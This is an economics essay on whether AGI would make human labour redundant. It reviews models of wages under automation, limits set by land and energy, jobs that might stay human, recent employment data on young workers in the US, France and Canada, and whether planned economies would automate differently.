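Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Suppose 1,000 workers, representative of the whole workforce, used to produce and earn a total of $30,000 an hour. If they earned only $25,000 in the AI economy, they could move to a "no-AGI zone", work the way they used to and make $30,000. The rest of the economy would lose only the $25,000 their work had been adding. In a competitive economy somebody would take this opportunity, so wages couldn't stay below the old level.

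The group has to be representative, since 1,000 translators couldn't feed and house themselves. The guarantee is therefore about average wages, and translators might still lose a lot. How quickly they lose it depends on what limits AI. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. But if compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, pay can drop suddenly. An anaesthetist might earn $150 an hour because no program can do the last part of her job. Once a program can do it with $20 of compute an hour, her pay falls to $20.

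The most important assumption is that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in a no-AGI zone would need farmland, metal and electricity, and they would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in that case, but he thinks the damage would be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is much less reassuring for people who own no land.

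### Starting from today's wages

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, their comment on Restrepo's paper, that his guarantee compares full automation with no automation. Workers today are somewhere in between, and they may have more to lose than workers in an economy with no automation.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, present a model that makes this easier to see. Producing anything takes many different tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some, and a machine is as good as a person at any task it can do. Suppose there are nine machines for every worker, an hour of work spread across all the tasks produces $10, and more of one task is a poor replacement for another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). As machines learn more tasks, output and wages change as follows:

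| Tasks machines can do | Output per hour of work | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 | $10 | 100% |
| 50% | $36 | $32.40 | 90% |
| 75% | $80 | $40 | 50% |
| 80% | $90 | $32.40 | 36% |
| 90% | $100 | $10 | 10% |
| 100% | $100 | $10 | 10% |

Wages rise at first because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, and those tasks limit how much the economy can produce. Between 50 and 75 percent automation, wages rise even though the labour share falls sharply. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) shows that this combination is possible in any competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output. With further automation, so few tasks are left for people that workers stop being scarce, and their pay falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

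Restrepo's guarantee holds in this example, because wages under full automation are no lower than they were without automation. But a worker who was earning $40 now earns $10.

Accumulating more machines can prevent the fall, but only while there are still tasks that machines can't do. With 90 machines per worker instead of nine, the wage at 90 percent automation would be about $277. At 100 percent it would be $10 however many machines there were. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. In one of their four scenarios, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they recover once investment catches up because a long tail of difficult tasks remains unautomated. In two others, machines can do every task within 20 years and within five years respectively, and wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, automation continues at its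 traditional pace and wages rise forever.

We can't use the model to calculate how low wages would go. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, calls Korinek and Suh's attempt to do so misguided, because equally reasonable ways of fitting the model to today's economy give completely different answers. Korinek later made the same criticism in the review he co-wrote with Trammell.

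Trammell compares robots that can do everything people can to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population. Once investors have built enough offices and factories for the newcomers, wages return to their previous level. He also argues that people could earn a decent wage even if a robot could do an hour's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because the electricity would then be worth as much as an hour's work and power companies would charge accordingly. A cheap robot in one industry lowers wages there, but this doesn't show that cheap robots everywhere would lower wages in general.

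But Trammell thinks wages could also fall because investors might move their money out of equipment that people use. Suppose capital earns a third of the income in businesses that employ people, and investors are content with a 10 percent return. If robot factories then offer 40 percent, investors will stop paying for delivery vans and dental chairs until those earn 40 percent too. By then, each worker will have an eighth as much equipment as before and earn half the wage. People in a no-AGI zone would have the same problem if they had to borrow money for their tools.

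Thompson and colleagues have other doubts about Restrepo's conclusion. Automation has tended to lower wages when it took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI companies might also gain so much political power that workers no longer receive what their work is worth. And Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, although microprocessor performance improved by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018, down from 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003. If progress is slow, people could remain cheaper than AI at many tasks for decades.

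One of their examples of slow progress is already out of date. When they wrote, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, was 16 percent, while the human average was 62 percent. Newer models have scored far higher. These scores don't measure how cheaply AI can do whole jobs, but the improvement is a reason not to rely on progress being slow.

### When land and energy are scarce

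Barnett argues that wages could fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. He treats AGI as an enormous increase in the number of workers, which could push wages down that far if something else workers need to do their jobs doesn't increase as fast.

In the short run, wages could fall because ordinary capital, such as buildings, roads and machines, grows more slowly than the number of AI workers. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American rail network would be a huge project. In the standard model Barnett uses, if workers receive 60 percent of income, a tenfold increase in the total number of human and AI workers with no added capital lowers wages by 60 percent. Barnett thinks wages might fall less, or not at all, because AI could also speed up construction and research.

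In the long run, AI workers can build as much capital as they need, but they can't build more land. With land included, the model becomes

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers (human and AI), K is capital and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, and c is the share of income that goes to landowners. If L and K both grow by a factor of m while W stays fixed, wages change by a factor of 1/mᶜ.

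How much this matters depends on c. If c is 5 percent, which is more than natural resources' share of income today, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital lowers wages by only 29 percent, and technology that was 41 percent better would make up for it. If c is 20 percent, the same increase lowers wages by 75 percent. To offset the fall, technology has to help people as well as machines. Trammell and Korinek find that wages fall if land is fixed, machines can replace people perfectly, and all technological progress goes into the machines.

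Barnett accepts that technology may keep wages up for many years, but he doesn't think it can do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding AI workers to the same amount of land lowers wages, much as population growth kept most people poor before the Industrial Revolution.

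In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and labor became scarcer. AI workers would remove this floor, since they need only energy to run. Suppose a field can either grow food for one person or hold solar panels that power AI doing the work of 50 people. If energy is the only cost of running AI, the field's rent would rise to what 50 people earn, and no worker could afford it. This would take a severe land shortage, though, because solar panels can also go in deserts, where people can't grow much food.

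Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will crash below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will before 2125. The argument about land does little to support the first number, because land is unlikely to become that scarce in 20 years. A crash before 2045 would have to come mainly from AI workers multiplying much faster than the buildings and equipment they use.

### From $20 an hour to $2

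Mia's hour was worth $20 because it saved six minutes on a server that cost $200 an hour. Her wage could fall to $2 if the server got cheaper or the AI got faster. If the AI became ten times as fast at invoices alone, she could switch to leaflets and earn $10. If it became ten times as fast at both tasks, she could earn at most $2 at either.

Patel says that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, because better models have made it more useful. This would help Mia if the software stopped improving. But if the rent doubles while the AI becomes 20 times as fast, the cost of replacing her still falls by 90 percent. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. That is about tenfold every two years, although the cost of running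 a model may fall at a different rate from the cost of training one.

If Mia works 2,000 hours a year, her income drops from $40,000 to $4,000. Whether she can live on this depends on prices. Her leaflets used to sell for $10 and now sell for $1, so an hour's pay still buys two of them. The same may be true of other things that consist mostly of work AI can do, such as legal advice or accounting. But she also needs things like food and housing.

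Suppose she used to spend $34,000 a year on goods and services that get cheaper along with AI, and $6,000 on land, energy and raw materials, either directly or through the price of other things. Bare necessities cost $10,000 a year, including $3,000 for land, energy and raw materials. The table shows what she would need after her wage falls.

| What happens to prices | Cost of her old standard of living | Cost of bare necessities | Her wages |
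|---|---|---|---|
| Everything falls by 90% | $4,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| AI-made things fall by 90%, land, energy and materials stay the same | $9,400 | $3,700 | $4,000 |
| AI-made things fall by 90%, land, energy and materials double | $15,400 | $6,700 | $4,000 |

In the first case, she is exactly as well off as before. In the second, she can barely survive, and she couldn't if land, energy and materials became a little over 10 percent more expensive. So she might not earn enough to live on even if AI made most things cheap. JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of lecture slides, similarly warns that energy could become relatively more expensive while the products of labour become cheaper.

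Mia might not get even $2. If the minimum wage is $15, no firm will hire her for work worth $2, and she will be unemployed.

She would also be fine on a low wage if she had another income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse and most people to become much richer anyway, through investments, pensions and government payments. They compare this to child labour, which largely disappeared from rich countries as families stopped needing the money. They run a company that is trying to automate all work, so they have an interest in making that future sound attractive. But they acknowledge that people who own almost nothing could starve if nobody helps them.

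### Workers and horses

In *National perspective* (1983), the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with the farm horses that tractors replaced. He argued that a worker who loses a job in one industry won't necessarily find one in another, any more than the horses did. Lower wages could delay replacement, just as feeding horses fewer oats might have kept them competitive with tractors a little longer. But tractors kept improving, and a horse needs a minimum amount of food to survive.

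Horses always had a comparative advantage in some job, the one at which they were least bad compared with tractors. But if a horse saved its owner $1 of tractor time a day and ate $2 of oats, the owner had no reason to keep it.

The comparison with horses is also weak because horses couldn't own tractors, whereas people can own shares in the companies that replace them. *AGI will not make labor worthless* adds that horses couldn't use new technology to become more productive. This is true, but using new technology helps people only while AI with the same technology is not a near-perfect substitute for them. In the table based on Korinek and Suh's model, extra machines had no effect on wages once machines could do every task.

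Horses did not become completely worthless either. Trammell and Korinek note that spending on them has fluctuated since cars arrived but has not approached zero, because some people like horses. Imas thinks people have a further advantage. Farmers only wanted horses to get the field ploughed, but customers may want a person to be part of what they buy.

Leontief thought the main difference between humans and horses was political. He wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He later joked that if horses could have joined the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget.

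For people, he proposed shorter working hours, with government payments to make up for the lost income. He warned against making employers pay the difference. If Mia's week became a fifth shorter and her hourly wage rose from $20 to $25 to compensate, the printing firm would save money by using the server instead.

This relies on governments continuing to listen to voters whose work they no longer need. Barnett and colleagues are confident governments will, because rich countries already redistribute a lot of income even though wealthy people would presumably prefer that they didn't. But those countries built their welfare systems while employers and governments still depended on workers, who could go on strike.

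Barnett and colleagues also offer Qatar as a model of how people could live off AI workers. Migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce, but most welfare benefits go only to citizens, who can retire at 50 on a generous pension. The arrangement suits the citizens because the migrants have no say in how Qatar spends its money. People could live off AI in the same way only if AI had as little power over governments as those migrants do.

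## Which jobs people might keep, and what employment data show so far

Mia's wage could fall to $2 an hour because the printing firm doesn't care who checks its invoices. But some customers care whether a person does the work, and some laws require it. People might also keep jobs checking what AI does, or doing the many kinds of physical work that robots are still bad at. Any of these could provide what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which firms may never automate.

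### Work that customers want a person to do

MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) begins with Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer staff and more automation, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each café. Coffee is one of the most standardised products in the economy, and machines have been able to make it for years, so baristas might be expected to be among the first workers replaced. Starbucks' chief executive, Brian Niccol, said customers were staying longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats.

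The essay explains this with a history of shopping. People once knew their baker and weaver, and buying from them had a social side. Factories separated the product from the person who made it. If machines can make most products for almost nothing, the human part will be scarce, and people may pay for it again.

Starbucks is weaker evidence than it seems that a taste for human service will protect jobs. A café can provide chairs and ceramic cups without a barista, and a machine could imitate the handwriting. The café in Stockholm has human baristas too, and it has hardly any customers. Starbucks also cut about 2,000 office jobs in 2025. Customers never saw that work, so their taste for human service may protect baristas without protecting payroll staff.

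Experiments find that people value human work for its own sake. In 2023 the psychologist Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-made pictures, randomly labeled as the work of either a human or an AI. People gave higher ratings to the ones labeled as human-made. Artists can earn money from this preference only if buyers can trust the label, and sellers who use AI have a reason to lie. This is less of a problem for musicians who play live, because the audience can see them perform.

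The preference also depends on who the product is for. Christoph Fuchs and colleagues found in 2015 that shoppers liked handmade products partly because the products seemed to contain love. Shoppers were keener on handmade gifts for people they loved, but not for more distant acquaintances. People who prefer handmade gifts may still be happy for machines to produce their pipes and car insurance.

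Even a strong preference for humans over machines may keep only a few people employed. Computers have played better chess than the world champion since the late 1990s, and fans still prefer to watch humans. But they mostly watch the same few players, and very few players can live on their prize money. Care work could employ more people because each nurse can look after only a few patients at a time.

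### Checking and answering for AI's work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check AI's work. In their account, the cost of automating a task falls as compute gets cheaper and AI learns more, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because people can read only so fast and some mistakes take years to appear. They point out that AI spread first to chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. They worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

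Suppose AI drafts a contract and a lawyer charges $100 to check it. One contract in 100 contains a serious error, which the lawyer would always catch. If an error costs the firm $5,000, the expected loss without a check is $50 a contract, so the firm saves money by not hiring the lawyer. If the law also makes the firm pay for its client's losses, raising the total cost of an error to $20,000, the expected loss is $200 a contract and the firm saves money by hiring the lawyer.

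But a second AI could check the contract instead. If the check costs $1 and catches 80 percent of the errors, the expected loss falls from $200 to $40, and the firm no longer needs the lawyer. Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI to check another gives false confidence, because AI systems may share blind spots, as Claudius and its AI chief executive did. If the second AI caught only 20 percent of the errors, the expected loss would be $160 and the lawyer would keep the job.

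So the lawyer's job depends on AI checkers staying bad at finding other AIs' mistakes. Developers can try to improve the checkers, for instance by training them differently from the systems they check. In some fields, simple software can do some of the checking. It can confirm that each line of a formal mathematical proof follows from the ones before, though it can't tell whether anyone wanted that theorem proved. People may find it easier to keep the job of deciding what they want than the job of checking the results.

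Catalini and colleagues don't expect there to be many human checkers. Junior lawyers learn to spot bad contracts by drafting contracts, so if AI does the drafting, there will be fewer experienced lawyers later. Meanwhile, senior lawyers turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. They say this leaves "a shrinking, over-leveraged layer of humans" who approve what machines produce.

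They also expect a growing business in underwriting AI, which means promising to pay if it goes wrong. This takes more money than work, so an insurer with large reserves could cover a million contracts with a small staff, and most of the profit would go to its shareholders. A person is harder to replace where the penalty is prison or the loss of a licence.

### Jobs the law reserves for people

Drivers in New Jersey are not allowed to pump their own petrol, as drivers in other states do, because a 1949 law reserves the job for attendants. Oregon had a similar law for more than 70 years but dropped it in 2023. A job protected by law can outlast the technical need for it by decades, as long as enough voters or an organised profession want to keep it.

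Legislators are already making such choices about AI. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, although licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work. Utah, by contrast, began a pilot in early 2026 that lets an AI system renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor. If the Utah patients do as well as other patients and pay less, doctors elsewhere will find it harder to argue that safe renewals require a doctor.

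More than a fifth of employed Americans have a licence or certificate for their work. But a licence usually restricts who may do a job, and employers still decide how many people they need. Suppose 20 radiologists at a hospital each read 50 scans a day. If AI writes the reports and the law requires only a radiologist's signature, each may be able to approve 250 a day, and the hospital would then need only four radiologists. The Ohio bill that would keep AI off company boards has the same limitation, because one person can sit on hundreds of boards.

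To preserve most of the jobs, a law has to require a set amount of human work. California, for example, requires at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care. Hospitals must pay for these nurses even if machines could do part of their work. They can't avoid the rule by moving patients abroad, but they might send scans to be read in a cheaper country if the law allowed it.

### Physical work

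The AI managers in San Francisco and Stockholm both hired human workers to handle the goods, though many people had expected automation to take over manual work before management. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement.

Robots work best in surroundings arranged for them. Factories around the world installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and most repeat a limited set of movements. Amazon passed a million warehouse robots in 2025 and still employed about 1.5 million people. Driverless taxis are a bigger achievement because city streets are unpredictable, and they already carry paying passengers in several American cities.

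Homes are even harder for robots to work in, since a plumber may find something different under every sink. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, but it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. This creates work for the operators, though their guidance may also train the robot to do those chores without them.

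Once robots can do physical work, their cost is unlikely to protect human workers for long. Suppose a robot costs $60,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for five years. That is $3 an hour before electricity, repairs and compute, or $6 for each hour of human work it replaces if it is half as fast as a person. A worker paid $20 an hour would struggle to compete.

The time it takes to build robots could protect workers for longer. If factories made 100,000 capable robots this year and doubled their output every year, the total would pass a billion only in the fourteenth year, and the world has around 3.6 billion workers. But once there are many robots, better software could reach all of them within days, so a job might survive for years and then disappear quickly.

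Electricians and carers would also be affected before robots could replace them, because office workers who lost their jobs would compete for physical work and push down wages. Training and licensing requirements would slow this more for electricians than for cleaners.

### How many people these jobs could employ

In 2023 the average American household spent about 5 percent of its budget on restaurants and takeaways, slightly less on entertainment, 2 percent on education and 1 percent on personal care such as haircuts, for a total of 13 percent. That total includes televisions and shampoo, which people don't buy for human contact, but leaves out nursing and childcare, which many people would want a human to provide.

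Suppose an economy has 100 workers and its consumers spend $10 million a year, of which 13 percent goes on services that customers want a person to provide. If half of that money pays wages of $50,000, it supports 13 jobs. Then AI cuts the price of everything else by 90 percent, while consumers go on spending $10 million. The number of jobs now depends on the elasticity of substitution, in this case between human services and the cheaper things that machines provide:

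| Elasticity of substitution | Share of spending on human services | Jobs for the 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (customers never switch) | 60% | 60 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 32 |
| 1 | 13% | 13 |
| 2 (customers switch readily) | 1.5% | 1 or 2 |

There are historical examples of both extremes. When farm machinery made food cheap, Americans ate only a little more and spent the savings on other things. Farming's share of American workers fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent now, while services grew. The economist William Baumol noted in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's time, so its cost rises relative to factory goods. Cinema orchestras also needed as many players as before, but they vanished within a few years once films had recorded sound, because cinemagoers were content with the recording.

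The calculation assumes that somebody still spends the $10 million. If nearly all income went to owners who saved half of it, every row would have only about half as many jobs. Human services could therefore employ most people only if customers strongly preferred services from humans and the people with money would spend it. Laws and slow progress in robotics could also add jobs, but verification probably wouldn't add many.

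### What has happened to employment so far

If AI were already making workers redundant, the effect should appear first in jobs that consist mostly of tasks it can do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, look for this effect in records from ADP, an American payroll company. They follow the same firms, which employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or speed up.

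They find no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups while rising by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier.

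Firms reduced these jobs mainly by hiring fewer people. Young workers already in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose a job. Their base pay hardly responded, although in the economic models much of the harm cheap AI does to workers comes through lower wages. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where they mostly used it to help with their own work.

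Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several reasons not to attribute the whole gap to AI. More and less exposed occupations had already followed different paths around the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys, which may be more representative because the ADP sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations. Exposed jobs also tend to need a degree, and the most exposed group did 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed before adjusting for education, but only 9 points worse afterward. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced the gap to 8 points, which could be due to chance. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of its real effect.

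French data show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are also ending, and firms that use AI intensively have about as many employees as one would expect based on other firms.

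In Canada, by contrast, the hiring rate for young workers has fallen less in the jobs where AI could most easily replace people than in jobs with little exposure to AI. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study of labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026, which compares the six months before ChatGPT with the latest six months for workers aged 15 to 29. The rate fell from 3.2 to 3 percent in the most replaceable jobs and from 4 to 3.3 percent in those with little exposure. In coding-intensive jobs it fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent in 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's authors, suggests that firms hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

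### Why the studies differ

Some of the difference comes from the age groups studied. In the American study, the 18-point gap for workers aged 22 to 25 shrinks to 5 points for those aged 26 to 30, and that smaller gap could be due to chance. A Canadian average for everyone aged 15 to 29 would therefore hide most of an effect like the American one. It also includes teenagers working in shops and restaurants, whose prospects may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI. Mehdi mentions American tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth, and says it is hard to separate their effects from AI's.

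The results also depend on what is measured. The Bank of Canada finds that people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work since 2019, relative to people with little exposure, even though they are no more likely to lose or leave a job. This finding and the Statistics Canada result can both be true. Suppose firms with 1,000 employees in total hire 30 people a month, and 100 people are looking for work. If 50 more people start looking, the hiring rate stays at 3 percent, but each job seeker's chance of being hired that month drops from 30 to 20 percent. The Bank's comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of the increased difficulty in finding work.

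All three countries have had weak hiring more than mass layoffs. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians, attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in their unemployment to weak hiring. Employers who are nervous about tariffs or interest rates leave vacancies empty, as do employers who expect software to do a trainee's work next year.

### Why this doesn't test redundancy

Most of these studies compare workers who are more exposed to AI with those who are less exposed, which can mislead in either direction. If offices and restaurants each employ 100 young people and 10 move from offices to restaurants, the offices have 90 and the restaurants 110. The offices then employ 18 percent fewer young people than the restaurants, although nobody is out of work. But if AI destroyed a tenth of the jobs in every occupation, the comparison would show no gap. In the American data, some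 young people seem to have moved to less exposed jobs, but not enough to make up for the losses. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 percent, while employment grew in every older age group.

Firms still use AI for only part of their work. Genre and Parpais report from a survey of some 7,000 French firms that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. These firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury, concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest.

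More time would not completely solve this. In the example based on Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for most of the transition and collapse only towards the end. An economist who studied only the first stage would conclude that automation was very good for workers. Good employment figures today therefore don't rule out full redundancy later, and the poor figures for young people don't prove that it is coming.

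Experienced workers in highly exposed jobs would be a better early test, because employers can't get rid of them just by leaving vacancies empty. A slow market for trainees would not easily explain rising layoffs or falling pay in that group. So far, US employment among workers aged 35 to 49 has instead grown by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs.

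## Whether AI would displace workers without capitalism

The employment figures from the United States, France and Canada all come from market economies, so they can't show how workers would fare under another system. A common reply to people who blame capitalism for the threat to jobs is that any organisation would rather get its work done with fewer resources. If AI let 100 soldiers handle supply paperwork that now takes 1,000, an army's generals would want the other 900 for something else, even though the army sells nothing and has no shareholders. A worker-owned company would have a similar reason to use the AI.

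However, the 900 soldiers would keep their pay and rations, whereas a private firm would probably dismiss workers in their position. Even if people lose the same tasks under every system, whether they also lose their livelihoods may depend on the system.

### Why a planner might automate more

In her criticism of Tugan-Baranovsky, Luxemburg made the stronger claim that a socialist society would use more machines than a capitalist one. She drew on Marx, who pointed out that a capitalist compares the price of a machine with the wages it saves, and that wages pay for only part of the work people do.

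Suppose a machine takes 80 hours of labour to make and saves 100 hours of work over its life. A planner who wants to save labour adopts it, because society gains 20 hours. But if the wages of the workers it would replace represent only 50 hours of labour, and the machine's price represents the full 80, a capitalist would spend 80 to save 50 and so does not buy it. By this rule, the planner uses any machine that takes less than 100 hours to make, and the capitalist uses only those that take less than 50. Luxemburg added that a socialist society might use some machines that saved no labour, for example to protect workers' health.

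Marx gave examples of employers who left machines unused because wages were so low. Americans had invented a machine for breaking stones, but English employers paid their stone-breakers so little that the machine would have raised costs. Some boat owners still used women instead of horses to haul canal boats. Mine owners turned to machinery only after Parliament stopped them from employing women and young children underground.

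Luxemburg's calculation probably exaggerates the difference, because the people who build the machine also work for wages. If they too receive half of what they produce, the 80 hours cost their employer only 40 in wages, and selling the machine for 80 would double his money. If competition held his profit to 10 percent, the price would be 44, and the capitalist would buy the machine to save 50.

The difference is therefore large only when machine makers earn very high profits, as some suppliers of AI hardware do. Nvidia made about $73 billion in profit on $130 billion of revenue in the year to January 2025, so its customers paid far more for its chips than they cost to make. A planner who supplied chips at cost could in principle automate jobs that a private firm would leave to people. But part of Nvidia's profit reflects a shortage of chips, and a planner facing that shortage would also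 have to save chips for the most valuable work.

The difference would soon become unimportant as AI took less labour to make. If the labour needed to make the machine halved every year, from 100 hours to 50 and then to 25, the planner would adopt it only about a year before the capitalist.

### Why a planner might automate less

Some economists think firms automate too much under capitalism. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, study jobs that pay people more than they could earn elsewhere. Economists call the extra pay a rent. It may come from a union contract, a licensing rule, or an employer who pays more to keep staff motivated.

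Suppose a welder earns $27 an hour, and her best alternative job would pay $20, the value of the work she would do there. If a robot can do her welding for $24 an hour, her employer saves $3 an hour by replacing her. But the economy as a whole loses $4 an hour, because the robot uses $24 of resources and frees her to do work worth only $20. A planner who knew these figures would keep her in the welding job.

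Acemoglu and Restrepo look for such losses in American data from 1980 to 2016. Automation pushed people out of jobs that, like the welder's, paid more than their alternatives, by about 35 percent on average. They estimate that the cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent, but that the loss of these jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the gain. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, quotes Acemoglu as saying that "you can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

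The pattern of wages supports this account. Within the groups of workers most exposed to automation, wage losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay, where one would expect to find jobs with rents. But the data predate language models. A real planner might also do worse than the ideal one in the model, because to judge whether to replace the welder, the planner must know what she would produce elsewhere and can't infer that from her current wage.

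In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms also automate more than a planner would, because each ignores the sales its rivals lose when it lays off workers. Falling wages make workers less worth replacing, but in the model they don't fully correct the excess automation, and workers who keep their jobs at much lower pay also have less to spend.

Luxemburg, Acemoglu and Restrepo could all be right, because they describe different workers. Stone-breakers earned so little that a useful machine wasn't worth buying, while the welder earns enough that an employer gains by buying a robot even though it is wasteful. A planner might therefore mechanise the worst-paid jobs sooner than capitalist firms would, and some better-paid ones later. But this applies only while machines cost about as much as people. If the robot's work cost $2 an hour instead of $24, a planner would replace the welder too.

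### Soviet factories

Soviet planners wanted automation. Jurevich (1979), in *Industrial Robots in the USSR*, described a state five-year plan for robots that would spare people dangerous and boring work and make better use of the labour supply. According to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*, Soviet leaders expected computers and robots to bring large productivity gains and better weapons.

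Soviet economists called displacement the "release" of workers. Iagodkin and Maslova (1965), in *Using Manpower Released Due to Technical Progress*, reported that employment fell by 94,400 in the coal industry and 112,700 in timber cutting between 1958 and 1962. Technology was one cause, and the country's switch from coal to oil and gas was another. They held that machines release workers under both capitalism and socialism, but that socialism had ended unemployment because other workplaces would always need the people released. In the Chelyabinsk region, enterprises released 15,500 people from their jobs in 1961, but only 3,000 of them left their enterprise.

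A Soviet journal was unlikely to report that unemployment had returned. But Iagodkin and Maslova admitted that it was harder to find new jobs for people in small towns without growing industries, and their figures show total employment rising from 99 million in 1959 to 107 million in 1964.

Soviet managers usually had little reason to let anyone go, because a factory with fewer workers received less money for wages. In 1967 the government tried a different rule at a chemical plant in Shchekino, south of Moscow. The plant could cut staff, keep its full wage budget, and use some of the savings to pay the remaining workers more. Within four years it had released more than 1,000 of its 6,800 workers, many of them by combining several jobs into one. The managers and the trade union were responsible for finding them other work. With the right incentive, Soviet managers shed workers much as private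 firms do, but the workers they released had a stronger claim to another job.

Many other factories hardly used the automation they had. *Robotophobia hits Russia* (The Press, 1983) relays a complaint in the Communist Party newspaper *Pravda* that factories were switching off the electronic functions of new machines and having the same number of people work them by hand. *The application of industrial robots in the Soviet engineering industry* (Cooper, 1984) describes a large robot programme that had trouble getting factories to adopt robots and use them well. A secret CIA report (1987) noted that American managers spent much of the day finding out about markets and technology, while Soviet managers' main challenge was getting enough equipment, materials and labour. A manager who has trouble getting labour has good reason to keep spare workers.

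This is poor support for Luxemburg's prediction, although she had in mind a society that aimed to save labour, whereas Soviet factories had to meet output targets. It is also weak evidence that a planned economy would protect people from AI. *The Soviet Union*, an essay on Soviet employment, gives the Hungarian economist János Kornai's explanation that full employment was a by-product of the drive for growth. Planners wanted so much output that labour ran short, and a job came to count as a right only later. AI that could do most work would end the shortage, and the Soviet government never had to decide what to do with millions of people it had no use for.

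### China and the motive to build AI

The Chinese government came closer to facing that decision in the late 1990s, when it exposed state-owned firms to more competition. The firms laid off more than 20 million workers, many of whom never found jobs as secure.

China's leaders promote AI for reasons well beyond profit. A 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and a 2025 policy aims for 90 percent adoption of AI agents and devices by the same year. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of those installed worldwide. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes Chinese developers who give away smaller and cheaper models. It calls this a bet by China that such models will spread widely and may bring it influence.

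But most of these developers, and many of the factories that buy the robots, are private companies that compete for customers. China is therefore good evidence that a powerful state will encourage automation for its own purposes, but it can't show how fast AI would spread without capitalism.

In an online discussion of Garrison Lovely's 2024 Jacobin article, which summed up the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity", one commenter objected that the Soviet Union had developed nuclear and biological weapons without capitalism. In 1980 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its output on research and development than the United States did, and the Chernobyl disaster suggests it was no more careful with dangerous technology.

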